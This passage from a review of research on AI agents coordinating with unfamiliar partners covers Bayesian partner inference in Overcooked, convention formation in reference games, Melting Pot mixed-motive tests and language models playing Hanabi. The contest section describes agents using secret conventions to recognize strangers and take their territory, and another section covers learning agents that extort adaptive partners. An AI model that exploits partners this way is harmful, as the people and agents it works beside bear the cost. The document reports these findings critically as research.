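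Even if the agent passed, it would have shown only that it can estimate a partner's competence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its memory represents the partner's general skill rather than the specific action the partner intends. The agent can also see the whole kitchen, so it never has to infer what its partner knows. The OvercookedV2 kitchens with hidden recipes would test that ability, and Zhang and colleagues suggest such benchmarks for future work.

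## Learning about a partner during play

Zhang and colleagues' agents picked up some information about a partner's skill during a game, although nobody had designed them to. Other researchers build this kind of learning into an agent. The agent starts with several hypotheses about its partner and uses Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities after each action:

P(h | a) = P(a | h) P(h) / Σ P(a | g) P(g)

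Here h is one hypothesis, a is what the partner did, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses g.

Suppose Alice and Bob are making a salad and can't talk. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be going for the lettuce, on the left, or for a plate, on the right. A counter is in the way, so she expects a cook who wants the lettuce to step left 80% of the time and a cook who wants a plate to step left 40% of the time. Bob steps left, and

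P(lettuce | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3

A second step left raises the probability to 0.80 and a third to 0.89. If he then steps right, it falls to 0.73.

The hypotheses can also be about what a partner's words mean. If a stranger calls an odd shape "the skater" and the phrase might refer to either of two shapes, the same calculation applies. A partner fetching lettuce already has a plan, and the agent only has to recognize it. But two people naming odd shapes may have no settled names yet, so they create a convention while they learn about each other.

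### Inferring a partner's task

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, applied this calculation to kitchens based on Overcooked. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, divides a recipe into subtasks, such as chopping the tomato or putting it on a plate. Each hypothesis is an allocation, which assigns every cook a subtask. Two cooks and two subtasks give four allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same thing. After each step,

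P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(actions at step t | state at step t, allocation)

where Π means multiplying over all the steps so far. The starting probabilities favor subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly. To find the probability of an action, a planning program works out how much each move would help with a subtask, and the agent assumes that cooks usually choose helpful moves.

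The agent then acts on the most probable allocation. If its partner has a different subtask, it plans a route that keeps out of the partner's way. If they share a subtask, it plans moves for both cooks as if it controlled them and makes its own, which can include passing food over a counter. It updates its beliefs about the allocation using only moves that both cooks have seen and ignores what it privately intended, much like the public belief in the Bayesian Action Decoder. Two such agents therefore tend to arrive at the same allocation without communicating.

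The table shows the average number of steps needed to finish a recipe, so lower is better. The uniform-prior agent starts by treating all allocations as equally likely, and the fixed-belief agent never updates its beliefs. The divide-and-conquer agent never shares a subtask, and the greedy agent ignores its partner.

| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | With one agent of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
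| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation's lead over the next two agents is small relative to the standard errors of about 0.8 steps. The fixed-belief agent learns nothing about its partner, so much of the benefit seems to come from a sensible first guess about who should do what. Updating that guess matters more when a recipe allows several orders and neither cook can finish alone. In those kitchens, agents that didn't update often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, because neither would put theirs down.

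Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people short scenes of two cooks and asked what each cook was probably doing. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities were closer to people's average answers than the other four agents' probabilities were, without training on human data. This suggests that the agent interprets behavior somewhat as people do, but the participants only watched, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work as their partner. Like Zhang and colleagues' agents, Bayesian Delegation never has to infer what its partner knows. It also needs a designer to supply the list of subtasks.

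### Learned types of partner

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, an agent that learns possible types of partner from recorded games between other agents. A neural network condenses a stretch of play into a few numbers and uses them to predict the player's next moves. A clustering program then groups these numbers into types of partner. TALENTS trains with simulated partners of each type and is given the partner's type during training.

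In a new game it has to work out the type for itself. It starts with equal weights on all K types and, after each action a by its partner, updates the weight w of each type c in two steps:

w(c) ← w(c) × P(a | c)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w(c) ← (1 − α) w(c) + α/K

If η is 1, the first update step is Bayes' rule. The second gives a little weight back to every type in case the partner has changed strategy. In the salad example, ten steps to the left would make the odds 1,024 to 1 that Bob wants the lettuce. If he then changed his mind and walked steadily right, Alice would need to see seven steps before favoring the plate. With an α of 0.1, she would need only two. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, an agent without the second update step kept its old belief and scored less in the second half.

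In one study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds of a harder version of Overcooked, with a different agent in each round. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either an ordinary best response to a population or an agent that had trained with similar simulated partners but didn't infer a partner's type. People also trusted TALENTS more than the ordinary best response. But with AI partners in the Forced Coordination layout, the ordinary best response scored higher than TALENTS. The researchers suggest that some simulated partners were so unhelpful there that TALENTS earned too little reward to learn the task well.

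*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* groups training partners by how well they play together and trains a separate specialist for each group. It then uses its intention-predicting networks to decide which group a new partner resembles. A small signaling game shows why this might help. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob scores 1 for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the number after each one. There are 24 codes that give each number its own action, and Bob can work out the whole code after seeing three different numbers. As the number of training partners grew, a single best-response agent increasingly relied on a fixed compromise, while choosing between specialists continued to work.

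In Overcooked, this method equaled or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents had a restricted view. All the partners were simulated. It's also unclear how much predicting intentions contributed to the result. When the researchers replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, the average score changed little, so the agent may mostly be recognizing a style of movement.

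### A partner who fits no known type

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on the list, even if they are all wrong. Suppose Bob wants neither lettuce nor a plate and wanders about, stepping left half the time. Each step left doubles the odds that he wants the lettuce, and each step right divides them by three. After ten steps each way, the odds are (2/3)¹⁰, so the added evidence has made Alice 98% sure that he wants a plate, even though he doesn't.

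The specialist method has the same problem, since it always picks the nearest group. The TALENTS paper argues that with a partner unlike any seen in training, its agent should do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. But the mathematical guarantee behind this covers only errors in predicting the partner's actions, and the best response to the type that best predicts a partner may still be wrong for that partner. The paper also acknowledges that TALENTS can adapt only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data. The human study suggests that many people are similar enough to those partners for the method to be useful.

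An agent could instead continue training after it meets its partner, which researchers call few-shot coordination. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao et al., 2023) tested this in Hanabi. Agents designed for zero-shot coordination did poorly with partners trained by other methods and needed millions of interactions to adapt to them. In most cases, agents trained with independent Q-learning, a basic method, adapted as fast as agents trained with off-belief learning, which suggests that preparing an agent for a first meeting doesn't help it learn from later ones.

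Adaptation may be slow partly because the agent relearns the game along with the partner. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing an agent's network into one part for the rules of the task and another for the partner's conventions. The agent then relearns only the conventions when its partner changes, and can keep what it knows about a familiar partner when they take on a new task.

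### How people shorten their descriptions

Psychologists use repeated reference games to study how people create conventions. A speaker describes one of several images, and a listener tries to pick it out. The images are often tangrams, figures made of geometric pieces that have no standard names. After each turn, both players find out whether the listener was right, and the same images come up again in later rounds. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a speaker begins with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and after three to six repetitions says only "martini".

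People who missed the earlier rounds often can't understand these short names. In a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, a newcomer replaced the listener after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again. Repetition alone doesn't explain the shortening, because descriptions didn't shrink when people wrote them for an imaginary future listener. The listener's words also influence the descriptions. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) found that partners who took turns as speaker described the same figure in increasingly similar ways.

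Hawkins and colleagues explain these findings with a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a player learns about a partner and a community at the same time. Let φₖ be the meanings that partner k gives to words, Θ the meanings that people in the community tend to share, and Dₖ what the player has seen partner k do. Then

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ)

The first factor is how well a set of meanings explains this partner's behavior. The other two make the player expect a stranger to talk like everyone else. One partner's odd use of a word mainly changes the player's belief about that partner. If several partners use the word the same way, the player starts to expect strangers to use it that way too.

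The model also explains why descriptions begin long. A speaker who wants the listener to pick object o chooses the message u with the highest utility

U(u) = (1 − w) log L(o | u) − w c(u)

averaged over the meanings the partner might have in mind. L is the probability that the listener picks o, c is the number of words, and w is how much the speaker cares about saving effort.

Suppose the speaker wants the listener to pick a square instead of a circle. She knows two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning "square" to this listener and a 45% chance of meaning "circle". If she uses one word, she has a 45% chance of misleading him. If she uses both, the chance that both mean "circle" to him is 0.45², or about 20%. About half the time the words contradict each other, and he has to guess. The logarithm makes a misleading message much worse than an uninformative one, so the extra word is worth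 the effort. Once he has chosen correctly a few times, she is more confident in each word and drops one. In simulations, the average message length fell from about 1.5 words to 1.

To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people in groups of four and had each person play a tangram game with the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter as a pair played and longer again when partners changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first one for the previous partner. Even pairs who weren't currently playing together came to use more of the same words. Speakers would have no reason to return to longer descriptions if they treated all partners alike, and their first descriptions would not get shorter if they started afresh each time. The hierarchical model predicts both patterns, but only in broad terms, because its simulated speakers had four words for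 two objects.

### Language models in reference games

A language model can see the earlier rounds, so it has the information it needs to shorten its descriptions. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models that accept images, and none became more concise without special instructions. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words for the same image. They behaved more like people only after detailed instructions to shorten their messages, reuse earlier words and then keep the resulting wording. But as a listener, GPT-4 improved over the rounds much as people do, so it could follow a convention that someone else was forming.

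The problem persisted in some later models. *TRACE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of people raised their accuracy from 78% to 96% over six rounds of a tangram game. Pairs of AI agents, using models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, formed no comparable conventions. Much stronger models have since come out, so the result may be out of date.

Language models can be trained to shorten repeated references. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from 2,000 television scripts of characters mentioning something again in fewer words. They trained models to prefer the full wording for the first mention and the short wording for later ones. In a game about describing everyday objects without naming them, the models then shortened their messages by up to 26%, and the listener, another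 language model, became more accurate. But a model could learn from these examples to say less the second time without considering what the listener has understood.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model in a simulated game, without examples of people shortening their descriptions. On each turn, the model wrote four descriptions, and they trained it to prefer the shortest one that a listener model understood. They compared only descriptions from the same turn, so the training never directly rewarded shortening descriptions over time.

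In games with people, the trained model still shortened its descriptions by 41% for photographs and 29% for tangrams, while listeners' success rose by 16% and 27%. Both parts of the training were necessary, because a model trained only to be understood wrote messages that grew 7% longer over the game, and one trained only to be brief communicated less successfully.

These results fit Hawkins and colleagues' explanation that a speaker who wants to be understood and to save effort will use shorter messages once earlier rounds have made them clear. The results don't show that the model keeps track of what a particular listener knows. A good test would be to leave the earlier rounds in view and tell the model that a new listener has taken over, since a person would then go back to the longer description.

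### When both partners adapt

If both players learn from a mistake, they can repeat it with their meanings swapped. Suppose a speaker says "martini" for one figure and the listener picks another. The listener then sees the right answer and learns that the speaker uses the word for the first figure, while the speaker sees the listener's choice and learns that the listener takes it to mean the second. If each adopts the other's meaning, they will misunderstand each other again. Hawkins and colleagues' simulated players gave less weight to older rounds, which keeps an early error from interfering for long, and their pairs became more accurate over time.

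Two partners who both adapt to each other can keep failing to coordinate, like two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Suppose two cooks have started different recipes, and each independently switches to the other's with probability r. They will match on the next attempt if exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2r(1 − r). This is never more than one half, and it is zero if both always switch or neither does. But if one cook always stays and the other always switches, they match at once, so adapting works best when one partner does more of it than the other.

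*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Its method restricts how partners adapt by training agents in levels, as in level-k reasoning. In its version of Overcooked, two cooks have to agree on one of three salads, and each supplies one ingredient. Each level 0 agent always makes the same salad. Level 1 agents train with level 0 agents and learn to wait and see which salad their partner is making. The level 2 agent trains with a set of level 1 agents whose policies no longer change, so it can't develop a private code with them.

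The level 2 agent learned to lead. It committed to a salad before its partner in about 80% of games, and the partner then usually followed. With adaptive partners it hadn't met, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the same kind of agent trained only with level 0 partners. Training in levels also raised the average success of all five other agent designs tested, so the training partners seem to matter more than the design. Agents that learned together in the ordinary way succeeded every time with their training partners but 19% of the time with others.

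If every partner can make all three salads, an agent can succeed by picking one and sticking to it, without learning anything about its partner. Biswas and colleagues therefore also tested partners who could make only some of them. The agent learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it to see how its partner would react. If the partner couldn't make that salad, the agent changed plans 61% of the time, but only 21% of those games succeeded. Its overall success rate of 77% must therefore depend heavily on good first choices.

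In a study with 25 people, teams completed 80% of their salads with the level 2 agent and 52% with PACE, an agent designed to explore and identify its partner's type. People also rated the level 2 agent as more adaptive. The level 2 agent's success rate rose over the five games of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. The rise could come from the agent learning about the person, or from the person learning to follow the agent.

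A leader can also guide a partner from a poor convention to a better one. Suppose the current convention gives 5 points per round, a better one gives 10, and 20 rounds remain. An agent that follows its partner's convention will score 100. If it tries the better convention for four rounds and scores nothing, it will finish with 160 if the partner then switches and 80 if it has to go back. The attempt is worth making if the partner has more than a 25% chance of switching, but if only five rounds remained, it would lower the agent's score even if the partner switched.

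*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents to make this kind of judgment. Some of the training partners know only one convention, and others can adapt to several but not all. The trained agent tries a better convention for three to six rounds before switching to the convention of a partner that doesn't adapt, while agents trained with most other methods switch after one to three. When conventions had different payoffs, trying for longer lowered the agent's scores by up to 5% with fixed partners and raised them by 10% to 50% with adaptive ones.

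The difference was largest in a manufacturing game where two agents have to agree on how to build an object. In the version where each way of building it had a different payoff, ConventionPlay scored 53.7 with adaptive partners on a normalized scale, and the next best method scored 14.5. Agents trained by the other methods and their partners often waited for each other to commit.

Both groups tested their leaders with AI partners that were either fixed or ready to follow. Two leaders paired together might each hold out for their own choice. A ConventionPlay agent gives in after a few rounds, but two copies that start with different conventions could switch at the same moment and still not match.

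## Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners with mixed motives

In Hanabi, Yōkai and Overcooked, everyone on a team receives the same score, so no player gains by misleading or exploiting a partner. Many encounters between strangers have mixed motives, meaning that the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Two drivers, for example, both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of games for testing trained agents with strangers, and most of the tests have mixed motives.

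### Testing with a background population

Each Melting Pot game takes place in a substrate, a game world with a map, objects and rules. Designers can train agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. In the test, these agents, called the focal population, share the substrate with a background population they have never met. A substrate and a background population make up a test scenario.

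The main score is the average reward of the m focal players in the game,

R = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ

where the sum runs over the focal players only. What the background players earn doesn't count.

Leibo and colleagues compare the designer to a maker of self-driving cars who doesn't know whether the cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In some scenarios, the focal agents are visitors, outnumbered by background players whose habits they have to adapt to. In others they are residents, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. A further test makes every player a copy of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In a game about chemical reactions, some agents did well in training but badly in this test, because each had specialized in one role and relied on others to fill the rest.

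To build the background players, the researchers train neural networks with special rewards for particular behaviors, then write simple scripts that switch between these behaviors. One player cleans a river only when others are cleaning it. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

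Some published Melting Pot scores come from tests without unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trained agents in four of the games on the sum of all agents' rewards and did not use the test scenarios.

### A kitchen and a river

One of the purely cooperative games is a version of Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, in which two cooks work in separate halves. One half is close to the tomatoes but far from the serving area, and the other is the reverse. Either cook can make soup alone, but they are faster if each does the jobs that are easy on their side.

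The background cook is skilled, half-trained or inactive. An agent should do its share of the work with a skilled partner and all of it with an inactive one. It therefore needs to judge its partner's competence, but it can assume that any partner who acts is trying to make soup.

In Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat in an orchard. As a nearby river fills with pollution, the apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to do it. Everyone benefits from a clean river, though each player would prefer that someone else clean it. The table shows four of the nine scenarios.

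| Focal players | Background players | What works for the focal players |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 who mostly clean, whatever others do | Eat apples and leave the cleaning to them |
| 4 | 3 who never clean | Clean together, so that apples grow faster than the others can eat them |
| 3 | 4 who alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Clean while they eat |
| 6 | 1 who cleans only while at least two others do | Keep at least two players cleaning some of the time |

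In both the first and last scenarios, a focal agent may see a stranger cleaning the river. To choose well, it has to know whether the stranger would keep cleaning if the focal players stopped, which it can't learn just by watching the stranger clean.

### What the other player wants

A game called Coins makes the incentives easier to calculate. Two players collect coins, half in one player's color and half in the other's. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but if I take a coin in your color, you lose 2 points. Suppose that when both players want a coin, each gets it half the time. My average reward for every two coins, one of each color, is as follows.

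| | You take only your color | You take every coin |
|---|---|---|
| I take only my color | 1 | −0.5 |
| I take every coin | 1.5 | 0 |

Taking every coin earns me half a point more whichever rule you follow. But if we both do it, we each get 0 points instead of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, taking every coin) even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

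If one player always cooperates, the other can exploit them, and the cooperator will average −0.5. Exploitation gains less against a partner who retaliates. Some of Agapiou and colleagues' background players cooperate until the focal player takes one coin of the wrong color, then take coins of either color for the next 100 steps. Against these players, a persistent defector soon averages about 0, while a cooperator averages 1. A partner model for Coins therefore has to predict how the other player will respond to being cheated, which is unnecessary in Hanabi.

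Conventions also change when players prefer some to others. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries of three colors, and a berry ripens faster when more plants share its color. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half prefer green in the same way. Each berry ripens with probability 0.00058 per step when the 348 plants are evenly split among the colors, and with probability 0.00174, three times as high, when they are all one color.

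A player who prefers red averages 1.33 points per berry in the mixed field and 1 point in an all-green field. If players eat berries as they ripen, the green field is still worth 2.25 times as much (3/1.33) to that player. In one scenario, four agents who prefer red join twelve players who plant green. The visitors do best by following the green convention, even though they would prefer a red one.

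### Training for the group's reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three standard learning methods, each in a selfish and a prosocial version. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, while prosocial agents learned from the average reward of all the players.

Prosocial agents did worse overall with strangers. In two of the coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial agents trained by two of the methods scored about as well as selfish ones in self-play but closer to random play in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Sharing rewards also makes learning harder, because an agent gets credit for apples that others picked and may become lazy.

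The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than random, presumably because selfish agents had little reason to start cleaning. The background players also usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, a benefit the main score doesn't measure.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with more games and modified agents. Prosocial training again did worse on average but better in Clean Up. This time it also did best in Stag Hunt, so the earlier result for that game may have depended on details of the agents. Both teams concluded that a good agent has to balance its own interests with the group's depending on the situation, which agents don't learn to do from either fixed reward.

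The scores of individual methods are less informative. In 2021, V-MPO came first of the three methods and a simpler actor-critic method came last, but in 2022 the simpler method came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a component they had added to keep rewards on a common scale. They also warn that they didn't tune the methods carefully.

Normalized scores can also mislead. The scale often runs from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent trained directly on the test scenario. In Coins, random play scores so badly that every method looks good, although none learned to cooperate. In the kitchens' skilled-partner scenario, random play beat the trained agents because it stayed out of the partner's way. Those agents had barely learned to cook because the researchers trained them without the usual extra rewards for intermediate steps.

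### The 2023 contest

On its *Cooperative AI Contest* page, the Cooperative AI Foundation invited teams to submit agents for four Melting Pot games and said that agents would have to cooperate to score well. The games were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls and can attack each other. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios whose background players they had kept hidden from the teams. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

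The winning entry used no learning. Its programmers wrote separate rules for each game and improved them by watching how they performed. In Clean Up, the agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others only eat apples. One cleaner leaves the river once it has recently seen at least two other players in the water, and the other leaves once it has seen at least three. If the background players clean when others do, the agents can start the cleaning and then leave it to them.

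In Territory: Rooms, the winner's agents begin by turning and firing a beam in a fixed sequence. They treat any neighbor that doesn't perform this sequence as an outsider, and later try to attack outsiders and take over their walls. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video in which two focal agents eliminate the only background player and then share the territory.

The line at the wall and the beam are private conventions, like the color codes of self-play agents in Hanabi, except that a programmer chose them. Here, though, these conventions helped the agents recognize strangers and treat them differently, and the contest scoring didn't penalize the agents for the harm.

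At least one other leading team used only hand-written rules, including one for a similar line-up at the river. Another combined a trained network with preset strategies. In Allelopathic Harvest, that team planned for its agents to recognize each other by turning blue, but it confused the codes for red and blue and did poorly there. Other leading teams beat the baselines with reinforcement learning, often adding extra rewards for behavior such as cleaning.

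High-scoring teams often left the background players with low scores, especially teams that used hand-written rules. Trivedi and colleagues say they hadn't expected learned agents to exploit the distinction between focal and background players, and hadn't considered hand-written agents. The top two teams also owed their rank to a few games and did badly in others. For future contests, the organizers suggest ranking entries game by game and measuring the welfare of all players.

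The final scenarios weren't entirely new to the teams, who could revise their agents during a practice phase after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51. But they couldn't see the background players' code.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the entries to find out which abilities lay behind the scores. They used labels for what each scenario requires, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They modeled an entry's expected score in a scenario as a product over seven abilities,

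expected score = Π λⱼ

where λⱼ is θⱼ if the scenario requires ability j, and ρ if it doesn't. The model estimates θⱼ, how likely the entry is to have the ability, and ρ, how well it does when the ability isn't needed.

The top entries had higher values of ρ, while some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and reciprocating. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. The winner's rules fit this explanation, but a generally competent agent would also have a high ρ. The ability estimates are rough because some of the labels apply to only a few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly.

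### Hypothetical Minds

An agent can also try to work out what kind of player it is facing. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built such an agent around the 2023 language model GPT-4. The agent writes down hypotheses about other players' strategies and tests them. It was evaluated in 30 Melting Pot scenarios without being told which strategies it would meet.

Their main example is Running With Scissors, in which two players collect rock, paper or scissors resources and then duel. Neither can see what the other has collected. The agent works in a cycle:

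1. The language model reads a record of past duels and proposes a strategy that would explain the opponent's play, such as "always plays rock". It also sees its best earlier guesses, so it can refine them.
2. For the new hypothesis and up to five old ones, the model predicts what the opponent will play next.
3. After the duel, each hypothesis receives a reward r of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Its value V then changes to V + 0.3(r − V).
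4. Once a hypothesis has a value of at least 0.7, the agent plans with it and stops generating others. Until then, it uses its latest guess.

Four correct predictions in a row raise a hypothesis's value from 0 to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which is enough. One mistake then lowers it to 0.23, and it needs three more correct predictions to recover. The agent can therefore drop a hypothesis quickly when an opponent changes strategy. This updating imitates Bayes' rule. But the language model generates the hypotheses during play, whereas the agents in the previous section choose from a list.

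Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other language model agents and two reinforcement learning methods, including OPRE, which learns responses to other players' strategies. The table shows the number of scenarios in which Hypothetical Minds had the highest average reward of the six.

| Game | Interests | Scenarios | Hypothetical Minds highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | Opposed | 9 | 9 |
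| Running With Scissors, eight players | Opposed | 8 | 6 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric | Shared | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mixed | 10 | 2 |

In the kitchen, it averaged 628 with a skilled partner, compared with 403 for the next best agent. Its lead with the half-trained and inactive partners was small relative to the variation between games. Each average comes from only five games.

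OPRE did best in the other eight prisoner's dilemma scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, while Hypothetical Minds often walked past nearby resources to reach distant ones. A fixed strategy can also do well in this game without identifying the partner. Hypothetical Minds had its clearest success with a tit-for-tat player, which copies the other player's last move. It scored 52.5 to OPRE's 37.4 by cooperating steadily and forgiving occasional defections. With some players who began by defecting, it defected in return until they started to cooperate, then did the same.

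The researchers removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered, but only in two-player Running With Scissors. Asking the language model for a hypothesis and a plan in separate steps worked better than asking for everything at once. Scoring the hypotheses raised rewards further. Refining them by showing the model its best earlier hypotheses helped most against an opponent that always plays the best response to the agent's last move. With scoring and refinement but without the prompts about the opponent's strategy, the agent still did well against adaptive opponents but struggled with fixed ones.

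These tests show that checking guesses against behavior helps in a competitive game, but not that it explains the agent's results in the kitchen or the prisoner's dilemma. The tests are also limited evidence of theory of mind, since the guess "always plays rock" can predict every move without describing what the opponent believes or wants. The agent needed human help too, because Cross and colleagues wrote the game's rules and the reasoning steps into its prompts.

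*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) has since extended the resident and visitor tests to language model agents.

### Findings that depend on a shared reward

When Hanabi agents score less with strangers than with their training partners, incompatible conventions are a likely explanation. In Clean Up, agents can score less because the strangers never clean, or more because the strangers do all the cleaning. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is therefore a poor measure of conventions in mixed-motive games. The contest winners also showed that a high score isn't enough to establish good cooperation, so researchers need to look at what the partners earned as well.

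Methods for interpreting signals also rely on the shared reward. In the cat and dog game, an Alice trained with off-belief learning gives up points to remove the barrier because she expects Bob to name the animal he sees. If Bob earned points whenever Alice lost them, he would name the other animal. In Running With Scissors, a player can gather rock in view of an opponent, wait for the opponent to prepare paper, and then switch to scissors. An agent can still rely on what the rules guarantee, but it can't assume that a partner's actions are meant to help.

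Adapting to a partner is also riskier when motives are mixed. An Overcooked agent that goes along with a partner's habits usually loses only some efficiency. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that learned to identify their opponent during a repeated prisoner's dilemma and switch to the best response. Another learning agent could exploit this by choosing moves that steered the adaptive agent's responses, and it obtained the larger share of the reward.

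The same adaptability could also lead to cooperation. When two agents that had learned this kind of extortion played each other, each one's attempts at it pushed the other toward cooperating. Agents trained with a mixed pool of fixed strategies and other learners also ended up cooperating. These results come from a two-player game with two moves, far simpler than Clean Up, where an agent may have to work out which of six other players is free-riding.

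## Language model agents in coordination games

Most of the agents described so far learned a game by playing it many times. A language model can start from a written description of the rules, as Hypothetical Minds did in Melting Pot. Language models are also trained on large amounts of human text, including published Hanabi strategy, so models from different companies may share conventions that none of them learned by playing. They can also use the meanings of words in the description to coordinate, which other-play is designed to prevent.

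These advantages make good results harder to interpret. A model that responds well to a hint may have inferred its partner's intent, or it may be following advice that Hanabi players have posted online.

### Seventeen models play Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. Every member of a team was a separate copy of the same model, and each model played ten games at each team size. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so the scores are higher than they would be under the published rules. The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

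- Watson describes the current position, including what hints have directly told each player about their cards.
- Sherlock adds deductions. If a red hint pointed only to Bob's second card, the prompt also notes that his first card isn't red. It includes strategy advice and asks the model to work out probabilities before moving.
- Mycroft omits the deductions. The model writes down its own and gets them back on its next turn.

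Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points even with Watson, and the other models less than 10. With Watson, OpenAI's o3 scored highest in teams of two to four, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in teams of five. With Sherlock, Grok-3-mini averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four, while o3 beat it by half a point with two players. Scores tended to fall as teams grew. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score about 18 to 23 points. R3D2, the trained agent that reads Hanabi as text, scored at least 20 in teams of two to four.

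Switching from the Watson prompt to the Sherlock prompt raised the average score by 4.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.6 for o4-mini. It lowered the scores of nearly all the non-reasoning models, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 dropped by 4.1 points. The two prompts differ in several ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the deductions. In a smaller test, Grok-3-mini played one five-player deck ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 16.1 points with Sherlock and 12.2 with Watson. With a prompt from an earlier benchmark, it averaged 14.5 with deductions and 15.4 without them. The deductions alone didn't help on this deck, so the gain from Sherlock may come mostly from its advice on how to play.

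Scores were lower with Mycroft than with Sherlock, by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that interprets each hint well can therefore still lose points by losing track of the game.

The study included one small test with mixed teams. Using Mycroft, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between, unlike many mixed teams of self-play agents. The two models evidently didn't depend on incompatible codes, perhaps because both had learned from the same human advice. But the test covered only one pair of models, and the lenient scoring hides some of the worst misunderstandings.

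Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on Hanabi. Imitating games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning using another model's ratings of possible moves worked much better, raising the Sherlock average from about 4.8 to 12.3. That is higher than GPT-4.1's average and about 3 points below o4-mini's.

The trained model also improved at a game in which ten agents choose numbers that have to add up to a hidden target. It won 73% of games, up from 61% before training, and a repeat gave nearly the same result. The researchers take this as a sign that its ability to cooperate carries over to other games. However, the agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low, so a model could do better by adjusting its number more sensibly, without considering the other agents.

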